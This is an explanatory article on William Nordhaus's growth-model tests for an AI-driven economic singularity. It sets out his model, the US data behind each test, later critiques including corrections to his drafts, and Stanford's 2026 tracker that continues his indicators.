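# William Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

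## The question and the growth model behind it

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, uses "economic singularity" to mean a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth set off by information technology. In 2015 he asked whether advances in computing and AI were bringing the US economy close to one. He built a growth model that produces such an acceleration, worked out which signs should appear in national statistics beforehand, and looked for them in US data. Most were missing, and he concluded that "the Singularity is not near."

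Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper dated September 2015. Nordhaus (2017) is a revised draft under the same title, dated 2 January 2017. He kept the growth model but dropped two of the tests, on the prices of capital goods and on wages, and added two others. Nordhaus (2021) is the journal article, published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in January 2021. His verdict did not change between versions. He called it tentative in 2015 and again in the published introduction, where he added that the tests can give early warning. The blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reproduces that introduction.

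Economists have a long tradition of expecting growth to slow. Nordhaus traces it from Thomas Malthus, through the "Limits to Growth" computer models of the 1970s with their scenarios of overshoot and decline, to Robert Gordon's 2016 argument that a shortage of fundamental inventions may hold growth back. Economists' standard models instead assume steady growth, with neither a slowdown nor a takeoff.

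The idea of a takeoff came mostly from people who build computers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was the first public intellectual of his generation to argue that AI and information technology would bring radical increases in economic activity. The case rests on the falling price of computing. By Nordhaus's series, the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year on average between 1940 and 2014. If that trend continues long enough, the argument goes, machines will match the human brain, after which, as the mathematician Irving Good put it in 1965, they can design better machines than people can. Nordhaus objects that this literature has no explicit economics. It tracks the growth of particular things, such as operations per second or storage, without weighting them by how much people value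 them.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to keep rising without much acceleration. Nordhaus thinks these two predictions are inconsistent and uses his model to explain why.

### Why cheap computing is not enough

Even if computing became almost free, the economy might not grow faster, because it also needs things that are not information. People need food, and making nearly anything takes labour, energy and materials. If these stay scarce, they can limit total output however cheap computing gets. Whether growth speeds up then depends on how far producers can use information in place of the scarce inputs.

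The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms shift from one input to another when their relative prices change. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1% relative to the price of labour. If firms respond by using 1.25% more computing relative to labour, the elasticity is 1.25, and computing's share of their spending rises because the extra quantity more than offsets the lower price. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, and computing's share falls. Economists call inputs "gross substitutes" when the elasticity is above one and "gross complements" when it is below one.

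In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2020) give everyday examples of good and poor substitutes. Food and other goods substitute poorly for each other, so people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods substitute well for handmade ones, so spending moved towards factory goods as they became plentiful. Left and right shoes are the extreme case of poor substitutes, with an elasticity of zero, so surplus left shoes are worth nothing.

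Nordhaus applies the same logic to consumers choosing between goods. If they readily switch to whatever is getting cheaper, spending moves towards the fast-improving industries and average growth rises. The economist William Baumol had described the opposite effect, arguing that industries with slow productivity growth, such as live performance, become relatively expensive and take a growing share of total spending, which slows overall growth. In Nordhaus's case, average growth rises only as far as the growth rate of the fastest industry, because this version assumes that the inputs to production grow at a rate that doesn't depend on what people buy. In 2015 he still called this a possible "demand-side Singularity", but by 2017 he had decided that growth without limit can come only from substitution in production.

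### The model

The production side of the model has two inputs. One is labour, L, which also stands in for everything else that grows slowly. The other is information capital, K, meaning computers, communication equipment, software and similar assets (his data also count research and development). A production function, the rule that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output, links them to output Y:

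Y = F(AK, L)

A is the productivity of capital. The product AK measures capital in efficiency units, so a machine twice as good as an older one counts as two of the older machines. A grows at a constant rate h, which is set outside the model, and labour grows at a constant rate n. People save and invest a fixed fraction s of output, while a fraction δ of existing capital wears out each year.

AI does not appear in these equations. In a later version of their review, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret the model as one in which AI changes the parameters, making capital a better substitute for labour and possibly also raising A.

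To get from the production function to a growth rate, Nordhaus needs one more quantity, α, the percentage by which output rises when effective capital rises by 1%. Nobody can observe α directly. Under perfect competition, though, it equals the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers, and statisticians do measure that. The growth rate of output is then

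g = α × (h + sY/K − δ) + (1 − α) × n

The first bracket is the growth rate of effective capital. Machines improve at rate h, and their number grows at rate sY/K − δ. The second part is the growth rate of labour. Output growth is an average of the two, weighted by the capital share. The capital-output ratio, K/Y, is the capital stock divided by a year's output. Its inverse, Y/K, appears in the bracket because an economy with a lot of output per machine can add machines quickly.

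Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital (US statistical agencies call TFP "multifactor productivity"). If they count machines without adjusting for quality, TFP growth in this model is α × h, so it can rise just because α rises, even if h stays the same. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that growth in the model speeds up although the rate of innovation never changes.

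What happens in the long run depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

If the elasticity is below one, effective capital outgrows labour and becomes abundant. Because capital is a poor substitute for labour, labour becomes the scarce input and collects nearly all the income. The capital share falls towards zero, and with it the weight on the first bracket, so growth falls to n, the growth rate of labour. Output per person stops rising. This result is harsher than anything in the historical record because Nordhaus left out technology that makes workers more productive. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek credit such technology with the roughly 2% annual growth of rich countries since the Industrial Revolution.

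**Elasticity equal to one.** Spending on capital and on labour stays in fixed proportion, so α is constant. Growth settles at a steady rate, and a little algebra gives it. On a steady path capital and output grow at the same rate g, so g = α(h + g) + (1 − α)n, which rearranges to

g = n + αh/(1 − α)

With constant labour and h at 10%, a capital share of one third gives growth of 5% a year, while a share of 80% would give 40%. The formula is very sensitive to α when α is large, and in the remaining case α is not constant.

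**Elasticity above one.** Capital replaces labour well enough that its share of income keeps rising as it becomes plentiful, towards 100%. Labour no longer limits production, and output becomes nearly proportional to effective capital: Y ≈ cAK, where c is a constant. Output per machine, Y/K, is then cA, which grows at rate h for ever. Put that into the growth equation and the growth rate becomes

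g ≈ h + scA − δ

A grows without limit, so g does too. Nordhaus describes the economy at that point as "information produced by information capital, which is produced by information."

The review by Trammell and Korinek separates two effects by first holding A fixed. With an elasticity above one, machines can then produce more machines without running short of workers, and this alone keeps output growing at a constant rate, without any new technology. In the limiting case of perfect substitution, A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A also rises, the growth rate itself increases over time.

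Nordhaus also traces Simon's error to this elasticity. Simon assumed that capital's share of income would stay about constant and concluded that workers would receive almost all the gains from automation. A constant share implies an elasticity of one, but computers that can do anything a person can do would surely push the elasticity higher.

### The simulation

Nordhaus was surprised by the result, so he ran numbers to check that it was neither a mistake nor relevant only in distant millennia. He held labour constant, let the productivity of capital rise by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Not much seems to happen for decades, but then growth, in his words, "goes off the charts after about 70 years". It passes 20% a year at around the time the capital share passes 80%.

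The change is slow at first because effective capital per worker has to grow enormously to raise capital's share of income substantially. This can be shown with a calculation that uses Nordhaus's elasticity but is not in his paper. In the standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, an elasticity of 1.25 means that the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises in proportion to (AK/L)^0.2, the fifth root of effective capital per worker. At a capital share of 40%, roughly the US level when he wrote, the ratio is 40 to 60, or two thirds. At a capital share of 80%, it is 80 to 20, or four. Moving from 40% to 80% therefore requires the ratio to rise sixfold and effective capital per worker to rise by a factor of 6^5, or 7,776.

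Improving machines by 10% a year would take about 90 years to do that on its own. It takes less time in the model because the number of machines grows too. If capital per worker also grew by 3% a year, it would take about 69 years, and in the simulation capital growth accelerates over time.

The result of the same arithmetic depends heavily on an elasticity that economists find hard to estimate precisely. The table gives the requirement for the same rise in the capital share, from 40% to 80%, counting only the 10% yearly improvement in machines.

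| Elasticity of substitution | Rise needed in effective capital per worker | Years at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 363 million-fold | 197 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 90 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 54 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 36 |

An elasticity of 1.1 and one of 1.5 both lead to a singularity eventually, but the waits differ by more than a century. We therefore learn little about timing from knowing only that the elasticity is above one. Slower improvement in machines also lengthens the wait, as Nordhaus notes. If machines improve by 2% a year, the 90-year wait becomes about 450 years.

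### Wages, saving and the limits of nature

In the simulation, wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, even as labour's share of income heads towards zero. Nordhaus compares this to a cake that keeps growing at a phenomenal rate, with nearly all of it going to capital and the crumbs to workers. Wages rise because capital is a good but imperfect substitute for labour. Workers still add something that machines do not, and it becomes more valuable when each worker has vastly more capital to work with.

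In the worked example, as the capital share rises from 40% to 80%, output grows 243-fold and the wage 81-fold, so labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. The capital-output ratio, with capital measured in efficiency units, also rises 32-fold.

Rising wages for "labour" need not mean rising wages for everyone. Nordhaus also considers an economy with two kinds of worker, in which information capital is a perfect substitute for unskilled workers and an imperfect one for skilled workers. Skilled wages rise as before, while unskilled wages fall along with the price of computing. If income support sets a minimum wage that people will accept, unskilled employment falls to zero. As a precedent, he cites nineteenth-century workers who could add several columns of figures at once, among them John D. Rockefeller before he went into oil. Employers valued the skill highly until calculating machines made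 it almost worthless. Nordhaus does not claim to know whether machines will replace unskilled workers in this way or instead replace doctors and professors while manual work survives.

The model assumes a constant saving rate, and accumulation would slow if people grew rich enough to stop saving. But Trammell and Korinek found in their 2025 revision that, under the usual assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration. Preventing it would require people's willingness to postpone consumption to collapse as they got richer. In their analysis, interest rates rise with the productivity of capital. Nordhaus's 2017 draft has them falling to zero, but his own equations do not support that, because when output is close to cAK, the return on a machine is close to cA, which rises every year.

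No economy can grow without limit on a finite planet if each unit of output takes a fixed amount of energy or material. Nordhaus answers that the amount is not fixed. The energy needed for a computation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, an early electronic computer that drew 150 kilowatts. This is a good answer for computation but a weaker one for food or houses. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious. They say growth of this kind cannot last for ever, but the economy could follow such a path for a while, until land or energy limits it. This is probably the right way to read the model.

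### Ever faster, but never infinite

In Nordhaus's model, both output and its growth rate are finite at every date. But the word "singularity" suggests a point at which something becomes infinite, and some accounts attach that meaning to Nordhaus. An article in *The Economist*, reposted by the site *Eureka all day long*, quotes his line about information producing information and then describes the singularity as "a point when output becomes infinite".

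Economists call the two possibilities "Type I" and "Type II" growth explosions. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity on a particular date. Trammell and Korinek classify Nordhaus's model as Type I.

If an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, output becomes infinite in a finite time. For example, if growth is 2% a year now, 4% once output has doubled and 8% once it has doubled again, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. Each takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, and output becomes infinite in year 50. In Nordhaus's model the growth rate also eventually doubles repeatedly, but it takes about seven years each time, because A improves by 10% a year regardless of the size of the economy. Since these intervals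 don't shrink, output stays finite at every date. For output to become infinite by a fixed date, economic growth has to speed up technological progress, as it does in some later models that automate research.

The model does not define when the singularity arrives, so Nordhaus had to choose a threshold. He dates the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in just under four years.

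## The tests and what US data showed

US growth was far below 20% a year when Nordhaus wrote, so he looked for changes that the model predicts well before that point. The 2015 paper had seven tests, one on consumer spending and six on production. Two were positive and five were negative. The 2017 draft kept the spending test but left it out of the final count. Of the six production tests in that draft, two were positive, three were negative and Nordhaus called one ambiguous.

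| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | Moves towards the goods that get cheaper fastest | Negative | Negative, outside the count |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Not on the list | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Negative | Negative |
| Capital share of income | Rises | Positive | Positive |
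| Capital-output ratio | Rises ever faster | Negative | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | Positive | Positive |
| Productivity growth outside the IT industries | Rises | Not on the list | Negative |
| Prices of capital goods relative to wages | Fall ever faster | Negative | Dropped |
| Wages | Grow ever faster | Negative | Dropped |

The 2017 draft gives the data behind each result, mostly in series that end between 2012 and 2015. The published article probably uses much the same data. Most of the spreadsheets that Nordhaus (2021) released for it in *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* date from 2014 to 2016, although he edited two productivity files in 2019.

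### Consumer spending

Economists call the drag on growth that Baumol described "cost disease". Concerts, for example, become relatively expensive because orchestras hardly become more productive but must match rising wages elsewhere to keep their players. Nordhaus calls the reverse case, in which spending moves towards fast-improving industries, "cost euphoria".

Nordhaus uses computers as an example. If their price falls by 10% a year relative to other goods and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, their share of spending grows by about 2.5% a year. That would have taken the share from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.6% a decade later, which is almost exactly what happened. But the shift did little for growth, because moving 0.6% of spending to a product that improves 10% a year faster than the rest adds only 0.06 percentage points to the annual growth of consumption.

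Nordhaus used official data that start in 1929 and cover up to 90 categories of consumption. He regressed the change in each category's share of spending on the change in its relative price. A positive coefficient means that categories lose share as they get cheaper, which is cost disease. The coefficient for the pooled data was 0.19, so a category whose relative price fell by 10% lost about 2% of its share. That implies an elasticity of roughly 0.8. He estimates the resulting drag on consumption growth at about 0.1% a year.

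But the coefficient fell from 0.90 for 1948–69 to 0.06 for 1969–90 and −0.17 for 1990–2013, when computers and the internet spread. A negative value points to euphoria, though this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A *Financial Times* column on the 2015 paper, which Gulf News reprinted as *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, reported that digital products' share of spending was falling because their prices were collapsing. The 2017 figures are more mixed. Six IT categories together gained share in every period, but between 1990 and 2012 internet services and information equipment gained while video and photographic equipment lost. Nordhaus also concedes that an average across categories might not reveal a single fast-improving sector that could in principle take over all spending.

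This result mattered less by 2017, because Nordhaus no longer thought that consumer demand could produce a singularity. Unlike information capital, films and games don't help to make more of the same.

### How well capital replaces labour

The model requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one. Estimates in the earlier studies Nordhaus reviewed fall on both sides of one. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues found values mostly below one in 1961, Ernst Berndt got about 1.2 in 1976, and Robert Chirinko concluded in a 2008 survey that the value was below one. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated about 1.25, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.7 for US manufacturing.

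Nordhaus made his own estimates from official data on US non-farm business between 1948 and 2014. His equation, slightly simplified, is

capital share / labour share = constant × [(A/B) × (K/L)]^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here σ is the elasticity, K/L is capital per unit of labour, and A and B are the productivities of capital and labour. If technology raises A and B at the same rate, A/B is constant, and a capital share that rises along with K/L means σ is above one. On this assumption, Nordhaus estimated σ at 1.08 for the whole period, 0.93 up to 1965 and 1.19 afterwards.

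But technology may favour one input over the other. When Nordhaus allowed for this by adding a time trend, the estimate for the whole period fell to 0.66. Both versions can fit the data because nobody observes A/B. A rising capital share might show that capital replaces labour easily, or that technology has been changing the balance between two inputs that replace each other poorly. The second explanation also implies that technology has raised the productivity of labour faster than that of capital, which is the reverse of what Nordhaus's model assumes. After he corrected for errors that persist from year to year, most of the estimates were not significantly different from one, and he concluded that the data provide weak evidence, if any.

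Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias about the 2015 paper, took the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be below one. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) found an average of 0.9 in the published literature and argued that even this is too high, partly because of publication bias, in which some results are published more easily than others. If they are right, the result of this test is closer to negative than to ambiguous.

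These figures all cover capital in general, including buildings and lorries, whereas the capital in the model is information capital. There was little earlier research on information capital, so Nordhaus compared how far the relative price of each kind of asset had fallen with how far its share of the capital stock had changed. Over 1929–2015 this gave an elasticity of 1.57 for information-processing equipment, well above the threshold for a singularity. For 2000–15 it gave only 0.71, and 0.60 for computers alone, although software was still at 1.25 and research and development at 1.93. The method is rough because it attributes the whole change in share to the change in price. Still, the computer figure is awkward for the theory, because computers are its main example of an input that gets cheaper and comes to dominate.

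### Productivity growth

The model's main prediction is that growth speeds up, which should appear in total factor productivity (TFP). Nordhaus compiled estimates by decade from 1890 to 2014. They show that TFP growth rose from the late nineteenth century, peaked in the 1950s and, in his words, "has slowed to a crawl since 1970". It averaged 1.0% a year for 2000–14, with no sign of acceleration. He calls the test "decidedly negative".

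Nordhaus notes that faster productivity growth would not have proved much, because it could have had other causes. The lack of faster growth is harder to explain away. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, followed a similar course after his data end. According to Syverson (2026), it grew about 1.5% a year throughout the 2010s, roughly half its earlier rate, in a slowdown that began in the mid-to-late 2000s and affected most of the world's economies.

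### Capital's share of income

The capital share was rising, as the model predicts. Nordhaus counted all income other than labour compensation as capital income and fitted trends to the years 1948–2015. For the whole economy, the share had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and by 0.47 points a year since 2000. The figures for non-farm business were 0.21 and 0.42.

The US share was a little above 40%. At 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100. That level corresponds to 20% growth in his simulation. Nordhaus gives a margin of 20 years either way for the date, depending on which years the regression covers. The real uncertainty is wider, because at the slower pace since 1990 the same rise would take about two centuries.

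He also doubts that information technology explains much of the rise. His measure of capital income includes depreciation, royalties on minerals, the income of self-employed people and even some labour income, and he cites work suggesting that much of the increase comes from either mismeasurement or housing. National accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves and count this rent as capital income. When housing becomes more expensive, the capital share can therefore rise even if machines have not replaced any workers. For these reasons, Nordhaus treats his estimates as an upper bound.

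Housing does not explain the whole rise in the capital share, because the share rose almost as fast in non-farm business, which excludes owner-occupied homes. Market power might explain more of it. A firm that can charge well above its costs makes extra profit, which counts toward the capital share even if its equipment is no more productive than before. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) credits the economist Matthew Rognlie with the argument that housing and such markups explain much of the rise, and still treats it as "a live objection".

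The wage test, which Nordhaus dropped after 2015, gives another reason for doubt. In the model, wages accelerate while the capital share rises, but US wage growth was weakest when the capital share was rising fastest. Real wages in private business grew by 2.6% a year in the 1990s and by 1.5% a year between 2000 and 2013, according to figures he kept in an appendix.

### The size and make-up of the capital stock

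As an economy approaches the singularity, its capital stock should grow faster than its output, and the gap should widen every year. The prediction applies to capital in efficiency units, so Nordhaus used official figures that correct for quality. In those figures, private capital as a whole shrank relative to business output, by 0.5% a year between 1960 and 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s and 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012.

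Information capital did grow relative to output, but more and more slowly:

| Growth relative to output, % a year | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 6.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Software | 18.2 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| All private fixed capital | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Nordhaus emphasizes that these assets are too small to raise the total. The slowdown in their growth seems at least as important, because the model predicts that growth in information capital will accelerate.

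In 2015 Nordhaus also used a related test based on prices. If information capital were becoming dominant, the average price of capital goods should fall ever faster relative to wages. The column in Gulf News reports that this was not happening. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but in 2012 buildings and other structures, including houses, made up nearly four fifths of private capital by value.

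The other positive result is the rising share of information capital, which should make up almost all capital near the singularity. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property (software, research and development, and entertainment such as films) together made up 4.6% of private capital in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. The increase since 1990 came entirely from intellectual property. The share of information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7%, and that of computers from 0.7% to 0.5%, because prices fell faster than quantities rose.

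Nordhaus projected information capital's share forward at its average growth rate since 1960 and found that it would not reach 80% within a century. With the combined figures above, the same method gives a date around 2150. At the growth rate since 1990, reaching 80% would take more than 400 years. The 80% threshold also doesn't quite match this measure, because it comes from the simulation, where it refers to capital's share of income and all capital is information capital. The projection is good evidence that information capital was far from dominant, but it can't reliably predict when a singularity would occur.

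### Gains the statistics might miss

Productivity may have been accelerating without the official statistics showing it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that nobody had a good way to measure. Nordhaus agrees that official figures miss some gains. Statisticians calculate the growth of real output by subtracting price increases from the growth in spending. If a phone improves but its price stays the same, statisticians who make no allowance for the improvement record no extra output.

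Phones were a clear case because, as of 2016, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for their quality. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to include and took pictures about as well as a separate camera costing $100 to $200. Varian estimated that people were taking 20 times as many photos as before. Nordhaus used this to estimate, very roughly, that consumers gained $25 billion a year, about a tenth of what they spent on phones, telecommunications and internet access. In 2015 he had also tried valuing digital goods by the time people spend on them, but none of these calculations suggested anything transformative.

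He then argues that only part of the error could affect the national total. In 2002, businesses bought 77% of the IT goods and services sold in the United States. If statisticians underestimate how good an airline's software is, the airline will seem to carry more passengers with the same inputs, and the gain will show up as airline productivity. The error could affect the total mainly through the IT that consumers buy directly, which came to about 2.5% of GDP.

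The 2017 draft contains an arithmetic error here. Nordhaus supposes that the statistics understate productivity growth in these consumer products by 10% a year, which he regards as an upper bound. He concludes that they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025% a year, which "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. The correct figure is 10% of 2.5%, or 0.25%, which is ten times as large.

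An error of 0.25 points a year matters when measured TFP growth is only 1.0%. If labour productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points, as Syverson's figures imply, the error could explain up to a sixth of the fall, and less if earlier statistics missed similar gains. So Nordhaus dismissed mismeasurement too quickly as a partial explanation of the slowdown. But correcting for it would still not suggest an approaching singularity, because even his upper bound would raise TFP growth only to about 1.25% a year, well below its level in the 1950s.

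Nordhaus's formal test was whether TFP growth had risen in the industries that use IT, as it should have if IT were improving much faster than the statistics record. He compared 1987–2000 with 2000–2014 across 34 industries and industry groups. TFP growth rose in 14 and fell in 20. It rose from 2.1% to 3.2% a year in air transport but fell from 1.1% to −0.2% in road haulage. Some of the largest increases were in data processing, film and broadcasting, which are themselves part of the information sector, and another was in oil and gas extraction. Computer manufacturing had by far the fastest TFP growth over the whole period, but its rate fell from 11.0% to 4.5% a year.

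Nordhaus found no broad acceleration and scored the test as negative. The test works best for industries such as steel or corn, where output is easy to count. Output in finance and health care is hard to measure, so this test, too, could have missed large gains there.

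## Whether the tests could give warning, and what they showed in 2026

Even perfect statistics might have shown Nordhaus very little. If AI transforms the economy only once it can replace nearly all labour, the years before that could look ordinary. A commenter raises this objection in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, arguing that the effect of AI improving itself ever faster once it crosses some threshold is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

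The problem can arise without self-improvement. Suppose all output requires 100 tasks in equal amounts. Machines take over one task a year at almost no cost, and the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks. Output per worker rises by 1% in the first year and only 2% in the 51st, so an economist looking at the figures halfway through would see nothing unusual. But output per worker rises by 11% in the 91st year and doubles in the 99th.

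In his 2017 draft, Nordhaus makes a similar point about aircraft. Labour productivity doubles when the number of pilots in a plane goes from two to one, but becomes infinite when it goes from one to zero. He writes that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas the singularity would replace human intelligence. He also expects superintelligent machines to take over automation itself and to automate tasks faster than innovation creates new ones. His growth model, which holds the elasticity of substitution constant, includes none of this. He therefore tests for a gradual change, although his description of AI suggests a more sudden one.

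Nordhaus nevertheless expected the signs to come early enough to act on. In his 2015 draft, he predicted that the shift of income from workers to owners of capital would "flash sufficient warning signals" for people to think about how to organize such a society. The 2017 draft drops the word "sufficient". He wanted economists to keep a "running scoreboard", and in 2015 he invited anyone worried about a singularity to repeat the tests and see whether the trends were changing.

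Within his model, Nordhaus is right about the warning. The table shows solutions to his equations, using the same values for labour, elasticity and the rate of improvement in machines as his simulation. The 20% saving rate, the 5% of machines that wear out each year and the starting values are illustrative and do not come from him.

| | Start | Growth reaches 10% | Growth reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
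| Year | 0 | 22 | 42 |
| Capital share | 40% | 56% | 75% |
| Capital-output ratio, counting machines | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Capital-output ratio in efficiency units (start = 1) | 1 | 5.6 | 23 |
| Yearly return on capital | 11% | 31% | 76% |

Growth takes about 20 years to rise from 10% to 20%, and the capital share rises by 16 percentage points before growth even reaches 10%, so anyone tracking the tests would notice. But the change is this slow only because Nordhaus's reply assumes that machines improve at a constant 10% a year. That assumption rules out what worries his critics, including the LessWrong commenter, who expects AI to speed up the improvement of AI. If it does, the same changes could take much less time.

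### Hanson and the Effective Altruism Forum

In a 2015 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted four of the model's six predictions about production as rejected by the data. He thought the paper "sets a good standard for future efforts", but noted that many other economic models of a singularity are possible and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better. This is a fair reading, because the negative results count against a singularity that comes from steadily cheaper information capital but are much weaker evidence about one that comes from automated research.

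In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion that began on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the article was published in 2021, the original poster asked whether the tests are a good check on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. One commenter read the results as showing that productivity was not accelerating and that the trends in capital and information technology allowed a singularity only after a century or more. Based on broad economic arguments of this kind, the commenter put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still saw a meaningful chance of one soon. Another participant guessed that Nordhaus, who gives no probability in either draft, would put the chance before 2100 at no more than about 10%.

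The discussion then turned to David Roodman's model, which he had fitted to thousands of years of world economic growth and projected forward. Someone asked whether Nordhaus's paper should outweigh that projection because it was more detailed. Max Daniel replied that each model is more detailed in its own way. Roodman's allows for random shocks but follows a single quantity and assumes little about what drives it, while Nordhaus's has no randomness but specifies several inputs and how they combine. Another commenter agreed with Daniel that Nordhaus's method is not inherently more trustworthy, because it relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and stronger assumptions about technological change.

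That commenter still expected growth to take off later than Roodman's model suggests, for two reasons. First, periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so roughly 40 years of relative stagnation make further stagnation more likely. Roodman left this clustering out of his model for simplicity, and the commenter thought including it would delay the takeoff by at least 20 to 40 years. Second, population growth may have driven past accelerations but is unlikely to do so again. The second reason is much weaker if AI systems can do the work of additional people.

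### Extrapolating the capital share

Nordhaus gets his date of about 2100 by extending capital's share of income in a straight line. That looks naive, because a share cannot exceed 100% and in his model it follows an S-shaped curve. Extending the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of capital's share to labour's, would fit his model better, because they rise in a straight line when effective capital per worker grows at a constant rate.

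The change makes little difference. At Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, the share rises from 40% to 80% in about 85 years on a straight line, or about 91 years if the log-odds keep rising at the rate that this initial pace implies. The date changes far more if effective capital starts to grow faster. The last column of the table shows this case, with the rate at which the log-odds rise doubling every ten years.

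| | Straight line | Log-odds at a constant rate | Log-odds at a rate that doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share after 10 years | 44.7% | 44.8% | 46.9% |
| After 20 years | 49.4% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| After 30 years | 54.1% | 54.5% | 82.8% |
| Years until 80% | 85 | 91 | 29 |

After ten years, the capital share on the accelerating path is only about two percentage points higher than on the others. Housing costs or wider profit margins could easily produce a gap of that size. After 20 years the gap is unmistakable, but by then the share is only nine years from reaching 80%. The capital share could therefore give some warning of a takeoff like this one, though probably not in its first decade.

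The 80% threshold for the capital share is also doubtful. At a capital share of 40%, machines that improve by 10% a year, as in the simulation, would add four percentage points to annual growth through their quality alone. The whole US economy has grown more slowly than that in most recent years, so US capital as a whole is probably improving more slowly than the simulated machines. If it improves by 2.5% a year and labour is constant, the formula for steady growth gives 10% growth at a capital share of 80%. Growth stays below the formula's value while it is accelerating, so the US economy could reach the threshold and still be far from 20% growth.

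### The capital-output ratio and interest rates

Nordhaus scored the capital-output test as negative because US capital had been shrinking relative to output. Whether this counts against a singularity depends on how statisticians measure capital.

In efficiency units, the capital-output ratio is AK/Y, and it rises in the model as machines improve. But it cannot keep accelerating, because as output approaches cAK, the ratio approaches the constant 1/c. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio is proportional to the fifth power of the capital share, so after the share reaches 80%, the ratio can only about triple.

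If statisticians simply count machines, the capital-output ratio is K/Y, and it eventually falls. With a fixed saving rate, the number of machines can grow faster only if each machine produces more output, which means a lower K/Y. In the solution of the model above, K/Y falls from 2.5 to 0.9 while the ratio in efficiency units rises 23-fold.

Nordhaus used quality-corrected figures, so he was right to look for a rise in the ratio. But if the corrections miss much of the improvement in machines, the official ratio behaves partly like a count of machines. It could then fall as a singularity approaches, just as it would if no singularity were coming.

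The return on capital, αY/K − δ, also rises in the model, yet both drafts say that real interest rates fall to zero. Nordhaus takes this result from John Maynard Keynes, who expected capital to become so abundant that people could no longer live off interest. As Nordhaus explains, Keynes was describing an economy with an elasticity below one. For an elasticity above one, Nordhaus reverses Keynes's result for capital's share of income but forgets to reverse his result for interest rates.

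The 2015 draft contains another mistake that follows from this. Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow when the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy, and Nordhaus writes that this condition "definitely will not hold" near a singularity. But it does hold in his model, where the return on capital is 76% by the time growth reaches 20% in the solution above. The 2017 draft omits the sentence.

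Correcting the sign gives a test that Nordhaus did not use and that might answer part of the main objection. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Real interest rates could therefore rise before growth does. The test works only if investors see the change coming, and rates also rise for other reasons, such as heavy government borrowing.

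### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

In 2026 a group of economists took up the idea of a running scoreboard. On 10 June the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its AI Economic Indicators, which provide regularly updated data on jobs, growth and AI adoption. Its research note, *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), also describes a monthly labour-market dashboard built with ADP Research. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), first called the Takeoff Tracker and later the Transformation Tracker, is the part that follows Nordhaus. Its team is Erik Brynjolfsson, Connacher Murphy and Phil Trammell, Korinek's co-author on the review.

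They keep three of Nordhaus's six indicators: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. They drop the elasticity of substitution because timely, consistent estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. They drop productivity gains missing from the national accounts because nobody publishes regular estimates, although they hope to add some from GDP-B, another of the Lab's projects. They also drop the capital-output ratio because its direction is ambiguous. Some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, but later each unit of capital should produce more and more, which lowers the ratio.

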